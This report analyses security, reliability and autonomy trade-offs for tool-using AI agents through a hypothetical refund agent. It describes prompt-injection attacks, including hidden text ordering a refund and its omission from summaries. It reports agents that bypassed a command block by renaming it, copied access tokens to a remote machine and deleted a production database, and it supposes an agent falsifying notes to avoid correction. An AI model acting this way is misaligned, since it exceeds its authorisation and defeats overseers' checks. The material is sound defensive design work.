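# Trade-offs between security, reliability and autonomy in deploying tool-using AI agents

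## What tool-using agents do and why their goals conflict

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is a request by the model for outside software to do something, such as read a file, update a customer's record or issue a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots and classifiers as agents, because the model in them does not control the workflow. A person who reads a chatbot's mistake can ignore it, but an agent's mistake may be a payment that has already gone out.

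Anyone deploying an agent wants it to be secure, reliable, autonomous, fast and cheap. No design maximizes all five, largely because of how the agent's loop works.

### The agent loop

A hypothetical customer-service agent for an online shop handles 10,000 emails a month with about 8 tool calls each, or about 80,000 calls in total. It issues 2,000 refunds a month averaging $50, or $100,000 in total, and the refund tool rejects any single refund above $200. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back.

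1. Software around the model assembles its input: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the email.
2. The model produces output, either a reply in words or a tool call. A tool call names a tool and fills in the details, for instance the number of the order to look up.
3. The software checks the call against whatever rules the shop has set, then runs it. The model itself runs nothing.
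4. The software adds the result (the order, its date, its price) to the model's input.
5. The model processes the longer input and produces its next call, and the cycle repeats.

The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool, when an error occurs, or when the agent reaches a limit on the number of turns. In the kettle example, the eight calls might look up the customer, the order, the delivery record, the refund policy and any earlier refunds, then issue the refund, add a note to the record and send a reply. The first five only read data, but the last three change something outside the model, and the shop cannot easily take back a refund or a sent email.

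Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, expresses much the same cycle in equations. At step $t$, the model $\pi$ samples a candidate action based on its current observation $o_t$ and memory $m_t$: $\tilde a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$. A validator then turns the candidate into a permitted action $\hat a_t$, and only $\hat a_t$ reaches the tools. Spending caps, approval gates (points where an action waits for a person or an automated check) and models that inspect each call are all applied between $\tilde a_t$ and $\hat a_t$.

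Errors can also build up in the loop, because a wrong result from the second call stays in the input for the remaining six. If each of the eight calls were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be right about 92% of the time. In the illustration, roughly 770 emails a month would then involve at least one error.

### Five goals and how to measure them

Security is how well the system prevents unauthorized actions and disclosures, including under deliberate attack. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a test environment with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email or paying a bill, and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted text in the data. They measured how often the agent solves tasks with no attack present, how often it solves them correctly despite an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. In some tests they ran several attacks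 on each case and counted it as lost if any of them worked, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

Reliability is how consistently the agent does the task correctly, across repeated runs and over time, so measuring it takes more than one run per task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and scored consistency of outcome as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0 on it, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. Always failing and always succeeding both score 1, so the score is of little use without the success rate. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months.

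They also excluded the severity of violations from their overall score, because averaging would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic.

Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does without a person's involvement. A workable measure is the share of consequential actions that run without a person's approval. Counting all tool calls would overstate autonomy, because in the kettle case five of the eight calls run unattended even if a person approves every refund, note and reply.

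Speed is the time from the customer's email to the finished reply. It should be measured for the slow cases as well as the median, since a few approvals that wait overnight hardly change the median. Cost is total spending, including staff time spent on review, divided by the number of tasks done correctly. Xu warns of costs that don't appear in a price list, chiefly retries and the growing input that the model has to process again at each turn.

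### Ordinary error and deliberate attack

Reliability and security both aim to prevent failures, but security must also deal with failures that someone causes on purpose. Schneier draws this contrast in his foreword to *Security Engineering*, comparing a program that has to survive random faults with one that faces an intelligent adversary, who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. He borrows his image from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which explains why protocols of only two to five messages look easy to get right but turned out to contain bugs years after publication.

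Rabanser and colleagues test reliability only under natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks, so a good score is not evidence that an agent is secure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to trigger, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of working attacks.

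In the illustration, an ordinary error rate of 0.5% on 2,000 refunds means 10 wrong refunds a month, or about $500. If 0.5% is instead the success rate of an attack, someone who sends 200 hostile emails has about a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Each success can be worth the full $200 rather than the average $50. The cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, and the attacker can try again with the wording that worked.

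### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The customer-service examples below are illustrations.

An overeager action is a step taken to help the user that exceeds what the user authorized. Suppose the shop owes a customer $320 and the refund tool rejects the amount, so the agent issues two refunds of $160. No attacker is involved and the customer is pleased, but the cap was there to send large refunds to a person. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects comparable cases involving real agents from developers' own reports. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by giving the command another name, and GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart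 a job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it and can do damage even when it finishes the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) classes this as a problem of authorization rather than capability. In response to one request to tidy up, three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file.

How often agents overreach depends heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model play the user and steer the conversation toward a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. Over 900 runs on three models, the average overreach was low, between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the rate at which a model did the specific thing being tested ranged from 1% to 94%. After they added a written rule against bypassing file protections,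 two of the models stopped doing so entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not. The shop can therefore learn little from a general score for overeagerness and would have to test what its own agent does when the refund tool rejects an amount.

An honest mistake is an error about the facts, often about an action's blast radius, meaning how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The shop's agent might delete an old delivery address at one customer's request, without knowing that forty colleagues share the account and still use the address. Agents also mishandle money. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service job, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

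Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. An email about a late parcel might include white text on a white background telling the agent to refund $200 and leave the refund out of its summary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent by comparing it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone uses a web form to insert commands into a database. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such boundary because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders can persuade to use its privileges for them.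 He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve.

The shop's agent is harder to protect from attack than most. A coding agent takes instructions from a user and encounters hostile text elsewhere, in a file or a web page. The shop's agent receives the attack in the same email as the request, and its whole job is to act on requests in emails.

The last of the four sources, and the most speculative, is a model pursuing a goal of its own. If training had somehow given an agent the goal of avoiding correction, it might falsify its notes on refunds so that reviewers found nothing to correct. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such behaviour in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. That was the company's judgment of its own models at the time, and newer models need to be assessed separately.

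Whatever the source of an unwanted call, the immediate response is to block it. The source matters for estimating how often such calls will recur. Honest mistakes are spread across the 80,000 calls, overeager actions are concentrated where the agent meets an obstacle, and injections occur when an attacker chooses.

### Two ways a check can be wrong

Any check in the loop makes two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of the 80,000 monthly calls are dangerous and that the check has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

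| | Check blocks the call | Check lets the call through |
|---|---|---|
| 79,900 harmless calls | 799 (false positives) | 79,101 |
| 100 dangerous calls | 90 | 10 (false negatives) |

About nine in ten of the blocked calls are harmless, although the check is right about 99% of harmless calls. Dangerous calls are rare, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps them. Making the check stricter would catch some of the missing 10 and add to the 799. Nor does the 10% carry over to attacks if the team measured it on accidents, because an attacker goes looking for the calls that the check misses. (Measured rates for real checks belong with the question of who approves actions.)

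### The goals in pairs

Security and reliability conflict when a security check stops legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that aborted the agent whenever it flagged a tool result as a prompt injection. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed markedly fewer ordinary tasks. A better detector than this 2024 one would reduce the loss, but the agent would still complete fewer tasks than it would without a detector.

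The conflict between security and autonomy is easiest to see in Claude Code, which by default asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic found that people get tired of clicking and stop reading what they approve. Users can instead put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, but any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. They can also turn the prompts off, which leaves them unprotected.

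Checks also take time. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip its action classifier, the model that judges whether a proposed call should run, so that routine coding is not delayed. It accepts less security there because it reasons that users can review those edits through version control. Security can also make an agent cost more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an agent defended against injection by CaMeL used 2.82 times the input text and 2.73 times the output text of an undefended agent on the median task.

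Unreliability limits an agent's autonomy more than it limits anything else. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable working alone, because no one is there to catch a failure before it takes effect. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

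A team can make an agent more reliable by having the model compare several candidate answers, or back up and try another route. These methods slow every task that uses them, so Xu recommends saving them for hard or risky steps. Choosing a stronger model can also improve reliability, but it costs more. OpenAI advises building the first version with the most capable model, then swapping in smaller ones wherever the results remain acceptable. A smaller model can probably look up an order, but it may not be good enough to decide on a refund.

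Autonomy usually saves time because nobody waits for approval, but it can add time on hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that Gemini and many Claude models took more actions as questions got harder. They also found that the computing used on the same task varied widely from run to run, so a team that lets the agent choose how many steps to take cannot fix the computing cost in advance.

A smaller model improves both speed and cost, but other design choices can improve one and worsen the other. OpenAI's software runs its safety checks while the agent works instead of beforehand. The customer waits less, but the shop pays for work that it throws away whenever a check finds a problem. For a refund tool, the shop would want the check to finish before the agent issues a refund.

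Some choices help two goals at once. Narrow tools, which can improve both security and reliability, are the clearest example. If the shop replaces a tool that can run any database query with one that fetches a single customer's orders, a hijacked agent can no longer retrieve everyone's addresses, and an agent working normally has fewer ways to pick the wrong table. OpenAI reports that some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools it needed before it saw any untrusted data, and attacks then succeeded in 7.5% of cases. Against the same model with no defence, the most effective single attack wording succeeded in 47.7% of cases.

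The method fails when the task and the attack require the same tools, which was true of 17% of their cases. The shop's refund agent has this problem because it needs the refund tool to do its job. Narrow tools can limit each refund to $200, but they cannot stop someone from getting one with a persuasive email.

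## Putting the goals in order

When two of the shop's goals conflict, someone has to decide which one takes priority. A team can rank its goals in a strict order, give each goal a weight and add up the scores, or set limits that no design may break and then maximize one goal within them. Setting limits works best for an agent that spends money, although the limits are hard to choose and protect only against the dangers they cover.

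### Three ways to rank

In the formulas below, $s_i(d)$ is the score of design $d$ on goal $i$, and higher scores are better. The designs and their scores are illustrative.

Under a strict order, a team compares two designs on the most important goal and moves on to the next goal only if they tie. Design $a$ beats design $b$ if

$$s_k(a) > s_k(b), \quad \text{where } k \text{ is the highest-ranked goal on which } a \text{ and } b \text{ differ.}$$

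Suppose the shop ranks security first, and one design stops 99.90% of attacks with automatic checks. Another stops 99.91% because a person approves each of the 80,000 monthly tool calls. At two minutes a call and $30 an hour, the approvals take about 2,700 hours and cost $80,000 a month. The shop would have to choose the second design for a gain of 0.01 percentage points. It would also have to prefer disconnecting the refund tool to either design, because that would be even more secure.

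One fix is to treat small differences as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. For example, a team might treat security scores within 0.1 points of each other as equal and rank the tied options by speed.

| Design | Attacks stopped | Time to reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.90% | 3 minutes |
| B | 99.84% | 2 minutes |
| C | 99.78% | 1 minute |

B beats A on speed, and C beats B on speed. But A beats C on security, because their 0.12-point security gap is large enough to decide the comparison. Each design therefore loses to one of the others.

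A strict order of goals causes no trouble when the top goal is a yes-or-no requirement, such as being legal. All legal designs tie on that goal, so the team can compare them on the others.

A weighted score lets every goal count at once:

$$U(d) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(d), \quad \text{where the weights } w_i \text{ add up to 1.}$$

One way to find the weights is the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare items two at a time. *Supporting architecture evaluation for ATAM scenarios with LLMs* (2025) mentions earlier work that used such comparisons to help choose ready-made software components. Here is a possible weighted score for the shop, with each goal scored from 0 to 10.

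| Goal | Weight | Refunds capped and checked | No cap and no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.4 | 9 | 5 |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Autonomy | 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| Weighted score | | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Security has twice the weight of any other goal, yet the winning design would let the agent pay any amount to anyone who sends a persuasive email. In the design's score, faster replies help offset the risk of a loss that could close the business. If the shop raised the weight of security to 0.5 and shrank the others in proportion, the capped design would win. The decision therefore depends on the exact weight given to security, which nobody could justify to one decimal place.

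The best defence of weighted scores is that the shop could put everything in dollars and count each danger as its probability times the loss it would cause. A ruinous loss would then count in full, instead of as four points on a ten-point scale. This method is reasonable for honest mistakes, because the shop can measure how often they happen. It is much weaker for attacks, because their frequency depends on what attackers learn about the shop's defences.

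A hard constraint is a requirement that no gain on another goal can buy off. The team maximizes one goal and rejects every design that breaks a limit:

$$\max_d \; s_k(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(d) \le c_j \text{ for every } j,$$

where $g_j$ is something to hold down, such as the largest refund the agent can issue, and $c_j$ is its limit. With a limit of $200 per refund, the uncapped design in the table drops out before anyone looks at its speed.

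In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) aim for an assistant that uses third-party apps to complete as high a percentage of tasks as possible, "subject to the security goals". Their system writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, before any text from the apps can influence it. It then matches the steps to installed apps and rejects any plan that would send information where the rules forbid it, however useful that plan would have been.

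Hard constraints have their own weaknesses. They cover only the dangers someone thought of. An earlier system, IsolateGPT, kept apps apart from one another but trusted the description each app supplied, and Li and colleagues used a malicious description to manipulate its planning. A limit can also be too tight. If the shop allowed no wrong refunds at all, no agent or human clerk would qualify. The method also doesn't reward a design for staying far inside a limit. A team can test a doubtful limit by loosening it slightly and measuring the gain. If doubling a limit would let the agent finish only a few more emails a month, keeping the tighter limit would barely reduce the agent's output.

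What enforces a limit also matters. The refund tool rejects a $201 refund whatever the model outputs. The shop can't enforce a 1% limit on wrong refunds in the same way, because it can only estimate the error rate from past cases, and a new kind of email can raise that rate overnight. Limits that guard against ruin should therefore be ones that ordinary software can enforce outside the model. A weighted score does little harm when it is used to choose among the designs that meet the limits.

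### Goals that never reach the list

All of these methods leave out any goal that nobody wrote down. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which goals designers overlook. The researchers examined 106 papers, each describing a system in which several language-model agents work together on a software task, most often writing code. The papers came from three literature surveys and a search that ended in November 2024. For each paper, the researchers recorded which quality attributes from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 it explicitly considered. These attributes are properties, such as security or speed, that describe how well software does its job. One paper could count toward several attributes.

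| Quality attribute | Share of the 106 papers |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability (mainly correct results) | 95.3% |
| Maintainability | 51.9% |
| Performance efficiency (time and computing resources) | 48.1% |
| Reliability | 37.7% |
| Flexibility | 28.3% |
| Compatibility | 11.3% |
| Security | 9.4% |
| Interaction capability (ease of use and control) | 8.5% |

The reasons designers gave for their choices follow a similar pattern. The most common was improving the quality of the generated code (48.1%), followed by imitating the way people do the work (29.2%) and managing computing resources (27.4%). Less common were producing results more efficiently and making the task easier (23.6% each), adaptability (18.9%) and variety of output (13.2%). Only three papers (2.8%) gave security as a reason.

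Of the ten papers that considered security, nine dealt with confidentiality (who can see data) and only one with integrity (protection against unauthorized changes), which is the kind of security a refund tool needs most. The paper on integrity described AutoGen, a framework for building systems of several agents. In one application, a "Writer" agent produced code, a "Safeguard" agent reviewed it, and a "Commander" ran it only after the Safeguard cleared it. Across 100 coding tasks, this arrangement detected unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote and reviewed the code.

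These percentages measure what academics wrote about, and a research prototype may leave out protections that a company would add before launch. Developers can usually discard a code generator's wrong answer, so security may have seemed less urgent than it would for an agent with a refund tool. The standard defines reliability as running without interruptions or failures, but an agent could meet that definition and still decide the same refund differently on two occasions. The table does not include autonomy.

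Still, a newer review, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap even in research on agents that do security work. It surveyed 100 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2026 and concluded that researchers had built agents able to act, but had not yet set limits on those agents' authority or made their behaviour auditable.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

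Software engineers can use the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to add forgotten goals to their list. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) described an early form of it, and *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) set it out in nine steps. Ideally, a team goes through these steps before spending much on building the system.

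The evaluators first explain the method, and a manager explains the business aims. The architect then presents the design and names its main approaches. A small group turns the aims into a ranked tree of requirements, and the evaluators examine how well the approaches meet the most important ones. Next, a larger group that includes users and maintainers proposes further situations and votes on them. The evaluators test the design against those with the most votes, then report their findings.

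Putting the goals in order starts with scenarios. A scenario is a short statement of an event and the response the system should give, with some way to measure that response. In one example from Kazman and colleagues, a remote user asks for a database report at a busy time and receives it within five seconds. They reject requirements such as "The architecture shall be modifiable and robust" because no result could show that the system had failed to meet them, and "The agent shall be secure" has the same defect.

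Scenarios come in three kinds. Use case scenarios describe normal operation, growth scenarios describe changes that the team expects, and exploratory scenarios put the design under extreme stress to reveal hidden assumptions. Attacks on an agent belong among the use case scenarios, since anyone who can email the shop can try one.

A utility tree organizes the scenarios. Overall usefulness is at the root, the quality attributes branch from it, and each branch divides into narrower concerns until it ends in scenarios. People rate each scenario high, medium or low for its importance and for how hard it will be to achieve. Kazman and colleagues prefer these coarse ratings because they found that people could not make finer distinctions reliably, so a precise weight for security, such as 0.4, would be hard to justify. In their sample tree, the participants first named security and modifiability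 as the main requirements, and building the tree led them to add performance and availability.

Part of a utility tree for the shop might look like this, with invented targets and ratings:

| Quality | Scenario | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Someone sends 100 fraudulent refund requests in a day, and automatic refunds stop at $5,000 | High | Low |
| Security | An email contains hidden text asking for another customer's address, and the reply does not reveal it | High | High |
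| Reliability | The shop runs the broken-kettle email five times, and the agent makes the correct refund every time | High | Medium |
| Autonomy | A customer reports damage to a $40 item, and the agent settles the case without staff | Medium | Low |
| Speed | On a busy day, 95% of customers get a reply within ten minutes | Medium | Medium |
| Cost | Email doubles to 20,000 a month, and the cost per completed case does not rise | Low | Medium |

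Rows with high importance and high difficulty deserve the most attention, so the shop should start with the hidden text.

The evaluators next look for sensitivity points, which are design parameters that strongly affect a measured quality. A parameter that strongly affects two or more qualities in different ways is a trade-off point. In an example from Kazman and colleagues, the speed of a communication channel is a trade-off point because raising it increases throughput but reduces reliability. For the shop, the wording of the refund tool's description could be a sensitivity point if a clearer description made the agent choose the right amount more often and affected little else. The refund size above which a person must review the case is a trade-off point. Lowering it catches more wrong refunds, but customers wait longer and the shop pays for more staff time.

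ATAM also records risks, including decisions that nobody has made yet. For example, the first row of the shop's table contains a risk if the shop has not decided what happens to honest customers after automatic refunds stop for the day.

ATAM identifies where goals conflict but leaves people to choose between them. *AgentArcEval* (2025) points out that ATAM handles trade-offs manually, using points that evaluators draw out of stakeholders, and that an extension called CBAM adds a cost-benefit analysis. The paper also finds little guidance on evaluating agent architectures. ATAM was also weak on security from the start. By 2000, Kazman and colleagues had worked out standard questions for performance, modifiability and availability, but were still working on security.

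Some researchers now want agents to do the evaluation. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026), one agent drafts scenarios and another checks whether the architecture could support them, producing a tree with a priority for every scenario. This could save a small team a lot of meetings. But setting the priorities means deciding what the business is willing to lose, so the shop's owner should do that even if software drafts everything else.

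### What a wrong refund costs

The shop can estimate the trade-off in setting the review threshold in dollars, using the same illustrative figures. If the agent gets 1% of its 2,000 monthly refunds wrong, those 20 mistakes cost $1,000 a month at an average of $50 each. Having a person review all 2,000 refunds for two minutes each takes about 67 hours and costs about $2,000 at $30 an hour, which is twice what the shop would save even if the reviewers caught every mistake.

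Reviewing only the larger refunds makes more sense. One review costs $1. A refund of $x$ dollars carries an expected loss of $0.01x$, so the review pays for itself when $0.01x > 1$, or above $100. If reviewers caught only 80% of mistakes, the threshold would rise to $125. If 200 of the refunds are above $100 and average $150, reviewing them costs $200 a month and prevents up to $300 in losses, for a net gain of up to $100.

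An attacker who sends 100 fraudulent emails and gets the maximum refund of $200 for each takes $20,000, or 20 times the monthly cost of honest mistakes. This assumes that every email works. That is pessimistic for hidden instructions, but less so for a plausible lie about a broken kettle once the attacker has found a story that the agent accepts. If reviewers could spot every such lie, reviewing all refunds would pay for itself as soon as the shop expected an attack of this size more than once every 20 months. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on a refund might find the story as convincing as the agent did.

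The $100 threshold protects much less against this attacker than against mistakes. Anyone who discovers it can ask for exactly $100 each time and avoid review. The 100 emails then yield $10,000, and another 100 bring the total back to $20,000. Lowering the threshold to $50 would halve the payment per email, but it would also send many more honest refund requests to staff, and the attacker could again make up the difference by sending more emails.

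So the shop needs to limit the total refunded as well as the size of each refund. On the assumptions above, refunds of $100 or less come to $70,000 a month, or about $2,300 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 on automatic refunds leaves room for busy days. Once the agent reaches that limit, a person must approve further refunds.

| Policy | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly loss from mistakes | Most that 100 fraudulent emails in a day can take |
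|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Review every refund | $2,000 | $0 if reviewers miss nothing | $0 if reviewers miss nothing |
| Review above $100 | $200 | $700 | $10,000 |
| Review above $100, with a $5,000 daily limit | $200 | $700 | $5,000 |

The daily limit has no effect in an ordinary month, because the agent does not reach it. If a batch of kettles turned out to be faulty, however, refunds to honest customers would reach $5,000 by midday and the rest would have to wait for staff. An attacker could also deliberately use up the limit to delay everyone else's refunds. The shop has decided in advance that the limit takes priority over speed and autonomy on those days.

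A patient attacker who stayed just below the daily limit could steal about $2,700 a day, or about $80,000 in a month. The shop therefore also needs a monthly limit, or a person who investigates any week when refunds are far above normal.

The shop can now state its ranking as constraints. No refund may exceed $200, automatic refunds may not total more than $5,000 a day, and a person must review any refund above $100. Within those limits, the shop maximizes the number of cases the agent completes correctly on its own.

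### Ranking each action separately

Besides issuing refunds, the agent looks up orders, adds notes to records and sends replies. A rule strict enough for refunds would slow down these other tasks for no good reason. Nie and colleagues make the same point about security work, where an agent that summarizes alerts poses different risks from one that changes access policies. This is the main reason to rank the goals separately for each action.

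Two properties of an action matter most, namely whether the shop can undo it and how large its blast radius is. A simple grid for the shop might look like this:

| | Affects one customer | Affects many customers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Adding a note to a record: speed and autonomy first | Editing the template for replies: reliability first, with tests before the agent uses the new version |
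| Hard to undo | Issuing a refund or sending a reply: autonomy first, within hard limits | Deleting customer records or emailing the whole customer list: security first, with a person's approval every time |

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentao*, which describes software that sits between a model and its tools and decides which calls may run. They list irreversible effects, such as deleting, overwriting, sending or publishing something, as a separate threat from actions that reach beyond the user's task. To limit irreversible effects, the software asks for confirmation, allows cancellation where the tool supports it, and fails closed, meaning it stops when a safety control is unavailable. It uses narrower permissions to address actions beyond the task. This supports keeping the two axes separate, although the paper describes a design and does not claim that it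 guarantees safety.

One argument against ranking the goals separately for each action is that actions that seem acceptable on their own can cause harm in combination. Looking up an address changes nothing, and sending a reply is routine. But if hidden text in an email makes the agent look up another customer's address and put it in the reply, the shop has disclosed personal data that it cannot get back, even though each call looked acceptable on its own. Small actions can also add up, as when an agent issues 100 refunds of $100 each, for a total of $10,000.

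People can also put an action in the wrong cell, as with the delivery address that forty colleagues share. Even reversibility can depend on who the other party is. The shop can probably recover a duplicate refund from a regular customer who wants to keep buying from it, but is unlikely to recover one from a thief. When the shop cannot tell which it is dealing with, it has to treat the refund as irreversible.

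A single ranking for the whole system avoids some of these difficulties, is easier to explain to staff, and needs less upkeep because nobody has to classify each new tool. For an agent that only reads data and drafts text for a person to send, one ranking is probably enough. For the refund agent, it would mean either reviewing harmless notes or letting large refunds through without review.

The shop can rank the goals separately for each action and still keep a few hard constraints for all actions, such as the daily limit on refunds and a ban on replies containing data from any account other than the sender's. Software can check the second by comparing the reply with the records the agent opened. When the shop is unsure where an action belongs, it should choose the stricter cell. If that is wrong, a few customers wait longer than necessary, and the shop can move the action after looking at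 some real cases.

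## Setting autonomy to match measured reliability

The shop's limits cap the damage from wrong refunds. How much of the permitted work the agent should do alone depends on how often it gets that work right. The team first chooses between a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent, then measures how consistently that design succeeds and estimates an upper bound on its failure rate. It then limits how many steps the agent may take before a person intervenes, and widens the agent's autonomy in stages. If the team changes an early choice, it has to measure again, because an agent that is reliable over 8 steps may not be reliable over 30.

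### A fixed workflow or an open-ended agent

In a fixed workflow, ordinary software decides the order of the steps and calls the model only where the work needs judgment, whereas in an open-ended agent the model chooses each step as it goes.

For broken-kettle emails, the shop could write software that runs the five lookups in a set order. The model would then decide whether the claim fits the policy and how much to pay. It couldn't skip the check for earlier refunds, because the software would always run it. Hidden text in the email could still sway the decision, but it couldn't add a step that looks up a stranger's address.

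A fixed workflow handles unexpected emails badly, such as one from a customer who wants to return one of three items, change the delivery of another and ask about a warranty. The shop can write workflows for the kinds of email whose steps its staff can list in advance, and leave the rest to people or to an open-ended agent with less authority.

Many real systems mix the two designs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance system that always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change their order.

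### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

If errors are independent and any one of them causes the task to fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about four in ten 50-step tasks. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows roughly ten times as many steps for the same overall success rate.

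The table assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but real errors are often neither. An agent that opens the wrong order may notice the mistake and search again. If it repairs half its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. Noticing an error doesn't help if the agent can't undo it, as when it has sent a refund to the wrong person.

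Errors also cluster. Suppose the agent misreads 2% of emails and gets half the steps wrong on those, but makes no mistakes on the others. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but about 98% of its eight-step tasks contain no error, compared with the 92% given by the formula. The formula therefore overestimates how many tasks fail, but understates how badly they fail, since each misread email produces about four wrong steps. An early error can also do damage without causing any later ones. If the agent picks the wrong order at step two, it may carry out the next six steps correctly on that order.

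Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives a useful first estimate of how often an agent will complete a task, but the team should measure success on whole tasks as long as those it plans to allow. It should check the steps the agent took as well as the result, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends. An agent might refund a customer the right amount but open three other people's records along the way, and a check of the amount would miss that.

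### Measuring consistency

The usual measure of consistency is $\text{pass}^k$ (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of $k$ repeated runs of a task succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its $\text{pass}^k$ on that task is $p^k$, so a 90% success rate gives 43% for eight runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a way of testing agents in simulations, gives the formula for estimating it from $c$ successes in $n$ runs:

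$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight qualifies, so the estimate of $\text{pass}^8$ is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is misleading. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. The formula is correct on average over many tests, but with ten runs it can only produce 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A team needs far more than ten runs to estimate $\text{pass}^8$ for a single task, but it can instead average the estimates over many tasks.

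A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions the agent can find but doesn't find consistently. pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a function and keep the one that works. The shop can't choose among refunds after issuing them, so it should ignore pass@k when a vendor quotes it.

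In benchmarks from 2026, agents solved far more tasks at least once than they solved every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran each task three times, and scores for succeeding at least once (pass@3) were two to three times as high as scores for succeeding every time ($\text{pass}^3$). In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one group at least once but only 15 all three times. In another group, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. Consistency also varied within a single model. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on tasks labelled "go" than on those labelled "stop", while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. These benchmarks are deliberately hard, so their scores don't predict how an agent will do on simpler tasks, but they do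 show that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to its reliability on a particular kind of task.

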